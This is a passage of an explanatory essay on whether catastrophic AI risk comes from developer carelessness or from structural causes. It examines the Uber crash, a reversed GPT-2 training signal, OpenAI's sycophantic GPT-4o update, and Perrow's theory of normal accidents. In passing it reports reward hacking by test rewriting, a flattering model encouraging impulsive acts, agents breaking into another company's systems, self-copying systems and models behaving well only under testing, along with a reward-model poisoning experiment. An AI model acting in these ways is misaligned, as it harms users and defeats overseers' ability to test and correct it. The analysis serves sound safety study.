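# Carelessness and structural causes as sources of catastrophic AI risk

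## Carelessness and structure as explanations of harm

Many AI researchers think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control, but they disagree about why it would. Much of the argument concerns the labs, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable AI models. Their products now include agents, AI models that carry out a task by taking many actions on their own, such as running code or sending messages. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, and it often fails in small ways. In reward hacking, for instance, a system earns a high score in training or testing in a way its developers did not intend. A coding model that has to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program.

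If a failure of this kind one day did enormous damage, one explanation would be carelessness, meaning that somebody failed to take a precaution that a competent developer would have taken given what people knew at the time. Another would be that some structural feature of the situation, such as incentives, complexity or divided responsibility, made harm likely whoever filled the roles. Better people and stricter habits correct carelessness. If the cause is structural, new people will run into the same trouble, so somebody has to change the rules or the incentives.

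In practice, carelessness and structural causes occur together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts and let them revise their answers after reading one another's comments. One respondent revised their answers because they thought bad competitive dynamics lie behind some quite severe scenarios, including "catastrophes resulting from corner-cutting on safety". Cutting corners is a form of carelessness, but it is rewarded by competition, which is a structural cause. People can argue for a long time about which is the real cause unless they first agree on what would settle the question.

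### Accident, misuse and structure

For years analysts sorted the dangers of AI into two categories, misuse and accident. Misuse covers harm that someone deliberately causes with an AI system, such as faking a video to disrupt an election. Accident covers harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, found both categories useful but thought that they focus attention on the last step before the harm. An analyst who thinks about misuse looks for a malicious person to deter or lock out, while one who thinks about accidents looks for an engineer who could have been more patient, competent or cautious. Both look for a single agent who could have prevented the harm by acting differently.

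Sometimes harm can't be traced to an agent who was careless or misused a technology. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of European railways before the First World War. On one prominent account, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped turn defensive fears into a general war. The trains ran as their designers intended, and nobody misused them. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this a structural view of risk. It starts from the assumption that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of risk.

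They thought that AI and the situation people are in can each affect the other. If AI helped states find one another's hidden missiles, a government that feared losing its power to retaliate might strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. The situation can also change how people build AI. Their example was the 2018 crash of an Uber test car, in which they thought commercial pressure had led engineers to accept a danger.

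The idea spread unevenly. Six years later, *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) still described the split into misuse and accident as common, and criticised it for neglecting structural risks. By then Google DeepMind had moved to four areas of risk, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), with Dafoe among the co-authors. The paper kept misuse and divided accidents into misalignment and mistakes. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. In a mistake, it causes harm without knowing it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. The fourth area, structural risk, covers harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or systems, and that no change to any one person or system would have prevented.

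This division classifies harms by what the AI system knew, not by what the developer knew or should have known, so it has no category for harm caused by a developer's carelessness. Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement of the paper still used the older term "accidents" for what the paper calls "mistakes". Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of scope, arguing that each tends to need its own approach and that many need norms or institutions that no single developer can supply.

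### The dispute over the word "accident"

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objected to both terms. (X-risk is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss.) Krueger expected "irresponsible, reckless, negligent deployment of AI systems", which he regarded as the default for any unregulated technology whose harms fall largely on outsiders. He argued that calling the result an accident excuses people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did, while calling it misuse suggests that someone intended the harm. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

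Several readers replied that the word "accident" excuses no one. John Wentworth, who works on alignment, associated it with industrial accidents in which the risk was painfully obvious and nobody had dealt with it. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind pointed to the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing. Shah thought the word "structural" was more likely to excuse people, because it suggests that the fault lies in the arrangement and with nobody in particular. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, observed that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also needed the word to explain to newcomers that AI might kill everyone even if the people who switched it on wanted nothing of the kind. Newcomers tend to assume that somebody would have wanted it to, and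 correcting this takes some insistence.

On ordinary usage I would not call the result for either side, and neither does the evidence.

Writers on road safety have been dropping the word "accident" because it suggests that no one is to blame, while aviation engineers still use it for any unplanned loss. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates crashes without assigning fault. Its report on the Uber crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is labelled a "Highway Accident Report", but in a statement at the back, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, says that the crash "was not an accident", because accidents are unpredictable and this crash was not. It is safest to use the word for harm that nobody intended and to leave the question of blame open.

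Krueger's better argument was about remedies. He granted that Shah had a good point, but worried that talk of accidents makes it seem that developers only need to take more care, when incentives will push them towards less caution. That worry holds whatever "accident" connotes. Krueger later added to the post that his main objection was to treating accident and misuse as the only two options, and Byrnes agreed with him on this. For example, if two countries fought a war with AI on both sides and humanity died in the crossfire, the systems might have done what their operators wanted, and neither side would have to be a villain.

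Lawyers make finer distinctions. A comment on Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone's forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists five levels. The table applies them to an invented case in which a lab releases an agent that shuts down a hospital's network.

| Level | What the lab wanted or knew |
|---|---|
| Intent | It wanted the network to go down. |
| Oblique intent | It had some other aim, and knew that the network would go down as a side effect. |
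| Recklessness | It knew that this might happen and released the agent anyway. |
| Negligence | It did not know, but should have. |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected it to know. |

Misuse corresponds roughly to the top row, and "accident" in Krueger's sense to the bottom one. The catastrophes he expects fall in between, in a range the older split does not name. Carelessness covers recklessness and negligence. Rob Bensinger pointed out a practical weakness of these terms when a reader of Krueger's post proposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness" or "gross negligence". He answered that a researcher who hears about the risk of recklessness may notice no reckless feelings and decide that the warning is for someone else. The scale also grades only one party's state of mind at a time, so it cannot show whether a more careful party in the same position would have done better.

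### Two questions in place of a share

Krueger wrote that "the large majority of AI x-risk" is structural. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the software tools available to agents, described the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical so far. These claims barely conflict, because Krueger was referring to future catastrophes to which incentives contribute, while the study covered harm to date from the large-scale use of agents as imperfect substitutes for human operators.

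Clarke and Whittlestone, whose post Krueger recommended as a primer, had already explained why it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the risk is structural. They treat structure as first of all a perspective that one can take on any risk, including those that others classify as accident or misuse. Shares also fail arithmetically. If a harm requires both a careless engineer and a pressing deadline, removing either one prevents all of it, so each cause accounts for 100 per cent of the harm and the shares add up to 200 per cent. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), most real AI risks are likely to combine several kinds of cause.

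Clarke and Whittlestone suggested asking instead how much structural causes matter to a given risk, and how far a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. Two questions make that concrete:

- Would careful people in the same situation have avoided the harm?
- Would the same people in a different situation have avoided it?

If more care would have prevented the harm but a different structure would not, the cause is carelessness. If the reverse is true, the cause is structural, as in the scenarios in which competent people lose control of AI without anyone making an error. If either remedy would have worked, the choice between them depends on which is cheaper and more dependable. If neither would have worked, the harm is close to what lawyers call a pure accident.

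Shah and colleagues exclude from structural risk any harm that could have been "avoided" by a change in one person's behaviour. Applied to single events, that rule excludes almost everything, even an avalanche set off by a skier, because the skier could have stayed at home. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe were writing about the level of risk, and if one skier stays at home, the next may set off an avalanche on the same slope. It therefore helps to ask each question about both the event itself and the long run of similar occasions.

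### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. (Clarke and Whittlestone mistakenly call her a passenger.) The NTSB found from the car's data that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to then wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if hard braking could no longer prevent the collision. They relied on the human operator in the driver's seat to step in, but she was streaming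 a television show on her phone.

A careful operator would very probably have avoided the crash that night. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond, and it named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. A careful replacement would have started out attentive, but few people stay attentive through months of uneventful loops. The research that the NTSB reviewed shows that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems and get worse at it as the system fails less often. This operator had completed the same trip 73 times without a crash. Other operators used their phones too. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 of them breaking its rule against phone use, although it seldom checked.

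The same operator might well have done better in a different situation. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. The second noted down unusual events and, in the NTSB's view, also helped watch the road and served as a reminder to the driver of her duties. Uber had also installed cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. After the crash, it brought back the second person and added a camera system that sends an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

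Uber's managers had created the operator's situation through their decisions, so the first question applies to them as well. Careful managers would have had several ordinary ways to prevent the death. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off because the car's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that the factory system might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe. Uber's engineers later solved the interference by changing the frequency of their own radar. The company also had no dedicated safety manager. It trained operators to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, but its software did not assume that pedestrians would do so. The NTSB traced Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision to an inadequate safety culture, meaning the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation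 treats danger when safety takes time or money. Uber had already caught operators with phones, so its conduct was arguably closer to recklessness than to negligence in legal terms, though the NTSB drew no such conclusion.

It is harder to say whether the same managers would have behaved differently in another state. Arizona imposed no requirements on companies testing with an operator on board beyond those for ordinary traffic, and the NTSB listed the state's weak oversight among the contributing factors. California had required permits since 2014, but its conditions did not include a second operator. Four months after the crash, and partly because of it, Pennsylvania issued guidance for tests above 25 miles per hour that called for either a second person in the front or enhanced training for a single operator. Uber had been testing in Tempe at up to 45 miles per hour with one person. The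 NTSB also noted that no comprehensive study had examined whether such state rules work. It is therefore plausible that the managers would have behaved differently in another state, but the case for this is much weaker than the case about the second operator.

The evidence on competition is even thinner. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, Uber's engineers disabled the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The NTSB recorded technical reasons, which were radar interference for Volvo's braking system and false alarms for Uber's own. Both accounts may be true, since false alarms would also make the car look bad. The NTSB's findings show a commercial motive most clearly in the decision to put one operator in each car, which Uber said allowed it to run more test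 vehicles.

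## How a developer's mistake could lead to catastrophe

Uber's managers skipped several ordinary precautions, and one person died. A single test car can hit only so much before somebody takes it off the road. For a similar lapse at a lab to end in catastrophe, four things have to go wrong together:

- A developer makes an error or skips a precaution.
- The AI system is capable enough, or has enough users, to turn the error into harm on a huge scale.
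- Nobody notices and steps in before the harm occurs.
- People cannot undo the harm afterwards.

Competent programmers often make errors, so an error suggests carelessness only if a reasonable precaution would have prevented or exposed it. How far the harm spreads depends on the system. A system that only writes text does harm through its readers, so the extent of the harm depends heavily on how many people read it. An agent can do harm directly by running code on other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. People using an AI system can also cause harm. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that whatever harm a rogue AI might do, a negligent, reckless or malicious person with AI's help is far more likely to do it, and much sooner.

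A check helps only if it tests for the right fault and if whoever sees the result can stop the system. When checks fail, developers can usually fix the error by restoring the previous version of their software. But that doesn't reverse any deaths the error has caused, and a developer may be unable to recall a system that has copied itself to computers elsewhere.

A catastrophe requires all four conditions, and greater capability can make several of them more likely at once. It makes an error more damaging, and it can also leave people less time to notice the error and fewer ways to reverse it. OpenAI has described two of its own errors in enough detail to show which conditions were not met.

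### The reversed training signal

In 2019, OpenAI researchers trained a language model, GPT-2, to write text that people prefer (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). They showed hired labellers the opening of a passage with four possible continuations and asked them to pick the best, which in one task meant the most "positive and happy" one. They used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people will like a text. They then trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning. GPT-2 wrote continuations, the reward model scored them, and the training program made high-scoring continuations more likely.

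A model that chases a score alone soon stops writing English. In a trial without any safeguard against this, GPT-2 produced strings such as "easily easily easily!" The researchers therefore added a penalty for straying too far from the text that the original GPT-2 would have written. Call the reward model's score r, the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation π, and the probability that the original model gave it ρ. Training then tries to maximise, on average,

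r − β log(π/ρ),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. The best possible result gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ·e^(r/β). In other words, the model still writes like the original GPT-2 but leans towards what people like.

While reorganising the code, someone on the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward used to train GPT-2. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, because the reward included a penalty for departing from natural language, and the model would have earned points for doing so. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, so the two reversals cancelled out and the penalty worked as intended. The model therefore kept writing fluently while being trained to produce the text that would score lowest. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, even when it was cheerful, so GPT-2 quickly learned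 to write nothing else, however innocent the prompt.

The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers halt the assembly line, so that any labeller could stop the training. In the team's more ambitious runs, labellers rated the model's latest output while training continued, so they could have seen such a change before the researchers did, but they had no way to stop the training.

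The error did little harm because GPT-2 was an experimental model that could only write continuations of about twenty words. The researchers could correct the sign and train it again. It is hard to call them careless on this evidence, since leaving a small text model to train overnight risked little more than a night of wasted training. Doing the same with a system that could act in the world would be much harder to defend.

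A developer could now get a similar reversal without any error in the code. In an experiment reported in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained a state-of-the-art reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single subject area, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. The reward model's preferences also reversed in seven other areas, and more completely than those of its underlying language model did after training on the same data. The experiment shows that a fairly small batch of bad data could be enough to reverse the preferences of a reward model, which most developers of language models now use to supervise training. Because the researchers chose harmful data on purpose, the result does not show how often such data gets in by mistake.

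### The GPT-4o update

The second error reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to a copy of OpenAI's first statement on the Longterm Wiki.

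In that statement, which a user of OpenAI's forum quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account a few days later. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and people tend to like agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

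Unlike the researchers in 2019, OpenAI's staff were awake and checking the model's behaviour. Their automated tests gave good results, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage it. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few testers were uneasy. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

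By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and complaints that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The checks before release had failed, but OpenAI could end the episode because it ran the model on its own servers and had kept the old version. Restoring that version could not undo anything a user had done on the new model's advice over the weekend. OpenAI named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns.

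The case for carelessness is stronger here than in 2019. OpenAI knew of the risk, had a written rule against the behaviour and heard a warning from its own testers. More careful managers would probably have held the update back. But the actual managers might have done so too under different rules. At the time, the tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and a model's general manner carried less weight. OpenAI has since committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good.

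### Would engineers test what they build?

The psychologist Steven Pinker has long argued that stories of AI catastrophe depend on engineers being fools. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he discussed standard examples such as an AI system that floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam. He called such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require engineers gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but idiotic enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine that is brilliant at everything except understanding what its makers meant. Pinker argued that weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence rather than a separate feature that engineers might forget to add.

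Pinker also appealed to engineering's safety record. Death rates from accidents in industry, transport and the home have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics and changed designs. He expected the same of AI, which engineers develop in small steps, test before use and keep adjusting. In *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science, he cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers just call their work building bridges, rather than "building bridges that don't fall down".

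Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook, drew nearly the opposite lesson. Pinker replied in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019), accusing Russell of imagining a technology without obvious safeguards and then announcing that safeguards are needed. They debated the issue at length in *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (Future of Life Institute, 2020).

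Russell argued that giving a machine many goals instead of one would not remove the danger. A thousand goals still amount to a single ranking of possible futures, and whoever writes them will leave something out. Nobody would think to list the colour of the sky, for example, though many people would be upset if it changed. A system that optimises hard will tend to push whatever is missing from the list to an extreme if that helps it achieve the listed goals. He also doubted that testing would expose the omission. Intel had checked the Pentium chip's arithmetic on billions of examples and still missed a fault in the circuitry. Testing a system more powerful than its makers would require simulating both the system and all the ways it might use the world.

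One of Russell's examples of ordinary engineers giving a system the wrong goal came from a conversation with Yann LeCun, then at Facebook. LeCun told him there was no real risk, because only a very foolish developer would release a powerful system worldwide with the wrong goal. Russell asked about click-through, the practice of choosing what people see according to what they are likely to click on. LeCun replied that Facebook had dropped it years before, and when Russell asked why, he said it had been the wrong objective.

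Pinker admitted that he may have overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. But he still thought ordinary safety work did not need to cover an AI turning humanity into subjects for cancer experiments, another standard scenario. He added that the complexity that makes a powerful system's failures hard to foresee would also make the system hard to build. Although Russell disagreed with Pinker's argument, he did not find it particularly plausible either that AI would destroy humanity, because he expected early warnings, after which people would solve the problem or restrict the technology. He thought they could do this only if somebody described the failures first, as nuclear engineers do when they ask what happens if molten sodium meets water.

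The GPT-4o update counts against Pinker's premise. OpenAI tested it in several ways, and the mistake didn't require anyone to be a fool, only to lack the right test and to trust their figures over a few people's unease. But the outcome is much what Pinker would predict, since the company noticed within days, reversed the change and revised its procedures. Facebook also corrected its objective, though only after using it on a global scale. Neither error was the kind that stops people from correcting it. One part of Pinker's case is clearly out of date. In the Popular Science extract, he knew of no project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, and thought the idea commercially dubious. Several labs now pursue it openly.

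Pinker still rejects the catastrophe stories. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he accepted that AI poses real dangers but warned that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. In November he returned to the difference between AI safety and AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), and discussed the subject on a podcast with the sceptic Michael Shermer, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026). Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disagrees with Pinker and called his public writing on the topic "dishonorable" in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026).

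In *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced Pinker's more general complaint that people who worry about AI reason through a long chain of dubious assumptions. That is a fair warning about any argument with four conditions, because each condition makes the whole less probable. How much less probable depends on whether the conditions tend to fail together.

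### Is there a known precaution to neglect?

OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy and knew enough to do so. A developer is careless only if it neglects a precaution like this. It is much less clear that any such precaution exists for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

In the comments on Krueger's post about accidents and misuse, Steven Byrnes split the problem into two tasks. The first is to write a "manual", a procedure that would let a single team build an AGI without causing a catastrophe that nobody wanted. The second is to get everyone who builds AGI to follow it. A lab that ignored an existing manual would plainly be careless, but without one, even a conscientious team could do everything it knew how to do and still cause a catastrophe.

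Krueger thought the division was misleading because it assumes that people need a manual, when they could agree not to build the dangerous technology at all. He thought that "never build AGI" would be easier to agree on than "don't build it until it is safe", and that a complete manual was an incredibly ambitious goal. He also objected to separating coordination from following the manual, since competing developers may not follow it.

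Byrnes accepted that following a manual requires coordination and said he had never meant to deny it. But he did not believe that people could put off AGI forever. If they can only delay it, they will eventually need the manual, and in the meantime they could use it to decide which designs to ban. His argument holds as long as a ban is temporary. But Krueger is right that refusing to build AGI is a precaution that a developer can take without any technical breakthrough.

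That matters for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will kill everyone. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that the labs' leaders are not especially reckless, since founders of new companies are usually too optimistic and inventors have often been killed by their own inventions. In their view, AI is unusual in how much harm a mistake would do. They say that no lab's leaders can give even a mildly detailed plan for dealing with technical obstacles known for over a decade. In October 2025, Soares and Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, discussed whether anyone can predict the behaviour of systems that developers have "grown" through training instead of crafting them part by part.

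Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI labs with bridge builders, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong with AI on the scale of civilisation. Trials alone could not show that a superintelligence meets the bridge builders' standard. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that something fails less than once in 100,000 uses would take about 300,000 trials in a row without a failure, all under realistic conditions. Bridge builders rely instead on a theory of loads and materials and on the record of thousands of earlier bridges, and nobody has an equivalent of either for superintelligence.

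If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, more care in writing code and running tests would not be enough. But their argument does not clear the developers of carelessness. An engineer who has no method for building a safe bridge, and who thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing, does not open it to traffic. In legal terms, going ahead with that knowledge looks like recklessness, whether or not anyone could have supplied a better method. The lapse would then lie in the decision to build and not in any step of the work. (A lab may answer that its rivals would build the system anyway, which is an argument about competition.)

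People who trust iterative testing can reasonably reply that bridge builders did not begin with a manual either, and learned part of what they know from bridges that fell. AI developers release a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, so on this view a fault should appear in a mild form before it appears in a deadly one. Developers can then write the manual as they go. Byrnes himself expected that some parts of it would have to wait until people knew more about AGI. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that its tests would never catch everything and said that real-world use helps it find the subtler problems.

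Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that superintelligence has to go right on the first try. They use the example of Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer who died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded, to show that brilliant people blow themselves up, but they add that his apprentice went on to develop better safety precautions. Other rocket engineers could learn from the explosion because it killed only Valier. Developers can likewise learn from AI failures while those failures stay small, but it is an open question whether what they learn will still hold for the first system whose failure they could not survive. There is reason to expect that it will if capability rises gradually and faults carry over from one model to the next, but not if capability jumps suddenly or a system behaves well only while people are testing it.

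Iterative testing can work only if developers act on the warnings they get. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy for some time before April 2025 without adding a test for it to the release process, and it overrode the testers who sensed that something was off. If iterative testing can work, this kind of neglect is one of the most likely ways for it to fail.

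## Why accidents happen in competent organisations

OpenAI's decision to release the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease looks like carelessness, but organisations with far more experience of danger and far stricter rules have also failed to act on warnings. Sociologists who studied reactors, spacecraft and nuclear weapons found that harm can arise even when nobody is unusually careless. Small faults can combine in a way nobody foresaw, or people can slowly get used to a warning sign.

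### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), he classified technologies by two properties. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see or understand. It is tightly coupled if trouble in one part spreads quickly because there is little slack. Steps cannot wait, their order is fixed, and the only substitutes are those the designers provided.

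The two properties can occur separately. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a department can find a substitute for an absent teacher or postpone the class. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because when part of it fails, people understand what has happened, even if they cannot stop it. The examples in the table come from a chart in Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001).

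| | Simple interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Perrow argued that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, two or more small failures will eventually combine in a way that defeats the safeguards and confuses the operators. The effects then spread before anyone understands what is happening. He called this a normal accident because, although rare, it follows from the way the system is built. In the purest case, "no one did anything seriously wrong". He considered the far more common accidents, in which a single component fails, to be preventable.

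### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor lost its usual means of cooling and shut itself down. Backup pumps started, but workers had left two valves on the backup pumps' pipes closed after a routine test, and a maintenance tag on the control panel hid one of the lights that would have shown this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened as designed to let steam out. It then stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours. A light on the panel indicated that the valve had closed, because it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

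During the Three Mile Island accident, emergency cooling came on automatically, and the operators cut it from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. No instrument measured how much water covered the reactor core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* says the operators judged the level from a gauge on the pressuriser, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system. That gauge was rising, and they had learned never to let the tank fill up. Meanwhile, more than 100 alarms went off, and the printer that recorded them fell an hour and a half behind. About half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped, and people in the area received on average about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

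Perrow counted four failures: the loss of the main water supply, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. The operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. "The system caused the accident, not the operators", he wrote, as quoted in the blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019).

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) put more weight on the operators. It found that the core would have survived despite the stuck valve if they had not cut back the emergency cooling. But a different crew would probably have done the same. Eighteen months before the accident, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The plant escaped serious damage because the reactor was running at 9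 per cent of full power and somebody shut off the leak after about twenty minutes.

The earlier incident at Davis-Besse is also evidence against Perrow's claim that nobody could have foreseen the accident at Three Mile Island. After Davis-Besse, engineers at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to warn its customers. An engineer at another utility had described the same sequence in a report, and an NRC official had pointed out the mistake operators were likely to make. None of these warnings reached the operators at Three Mile Island. A 1974 government study implied that an accident of this kind was due by the time it happened, given how many years American reactors had been running.

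Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, replied that such warnings stand out only after an accident. Utilities were sending the NRC some 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and nobody had a workable system for analysing them. Some experts at Babcock & Wilcox also feared that the proposed instruction would cause the overfilling that operators were trained to prevent. The company issued the instruction after the accident, but within months it proved dangerous at another plant and had to be revised.

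This explains why the engineers' memo stalled, but it does not show that the delay was unavoidable. The memo was about a specific mistake that operators had already made at a plant, and for well over a year nobody at the manufacturer settled whether the engineers were right. Perrow's theory fits the events in the control room much better than it fits the manufacturer's handling of the memo.

### When safeguards cause accidents

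Adding a backup for a part that might fail also adds another part that can interact with the rest of the system. The misleading light at Three Mile Island was a safety measure, added after the relief valve had failed once before. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) cites a 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium installed inside the reactor as an extra precaution broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

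Backups can also share a weakness. A Lockheed airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off all the oil plugs. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one lapse disables several safeguards that people had counted as independent. And a backup may encourage people to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

Perrow concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign some technologies that could kill hundreds of people at once. Dulac and colleagues share his distrust of backups but think he gave up too soon, because he considered few other ways to make a system safer. Engineers can often replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove needless complexity or build in more slack. They can also limit the harm from an accident without predicting its cause, as shipbuilders do when they fit lifeboats.

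### High-reliability organisations

Some organisations seemed to contradict Perrow. In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, began studying US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other hazardous operations that had very few disasters. They and the organisational theorist Karl Weick described what these "high-reliability organisations" had in common.

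Perrow had argued that a complex, tightly coupled system makes contradictory demands on its managers. They must give orders from the top because trouble spreads fast, but they must also rely on the judgement of the people closest to the trouble because it is hard to understand. The carrier crews appeared to manage both. They kept the navy's ordinary chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing. Long training had taught everyone to react to an emergency in the same way, so commanders could trust others to make decisions that they had no time to make themselves. Anyone who noticed a problem was responsible for it until it was solved or somebody better placed took it over. At least three people controlled the setting of the gear that catches a landing aircraft. These organisations could not risk learning from disasters, so they learned from near misses, simulations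 and stories. Their leaders also treated safety as a goal as important as performance.

Air traffic controllers rely more on separation. They divide the sky into sectors, with strict rules for handing an aircraft from one to the next, and keep aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

Dulac and colleagues argue that this is why the research does not refute Perrow. Spacing aircraft out makes the system loosely coupled, and a carrier in peacetime, when the researchers visited, can delay its flights or send them elsewhere in bad weather. La Porte himself wrote, with Paula Consolini, that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". A system that its operators understand so well is not interactively complex by Perrow's definition. The sailor's authority is also limited to stopping a landing. When many people make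 larger decisions locally, the results can conflict. In the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable did not know how their decisions affected one another's.

The criticism of the theory is sound, but the practical lesson still holds. People created slack by dividing the sky into sectors, and Perrow agreed that this had made air traffic control less tightly coupled. A competent organisation can therefore sometimes loosen the coupling in its own systems, if it is willing to give up some speed.

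### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

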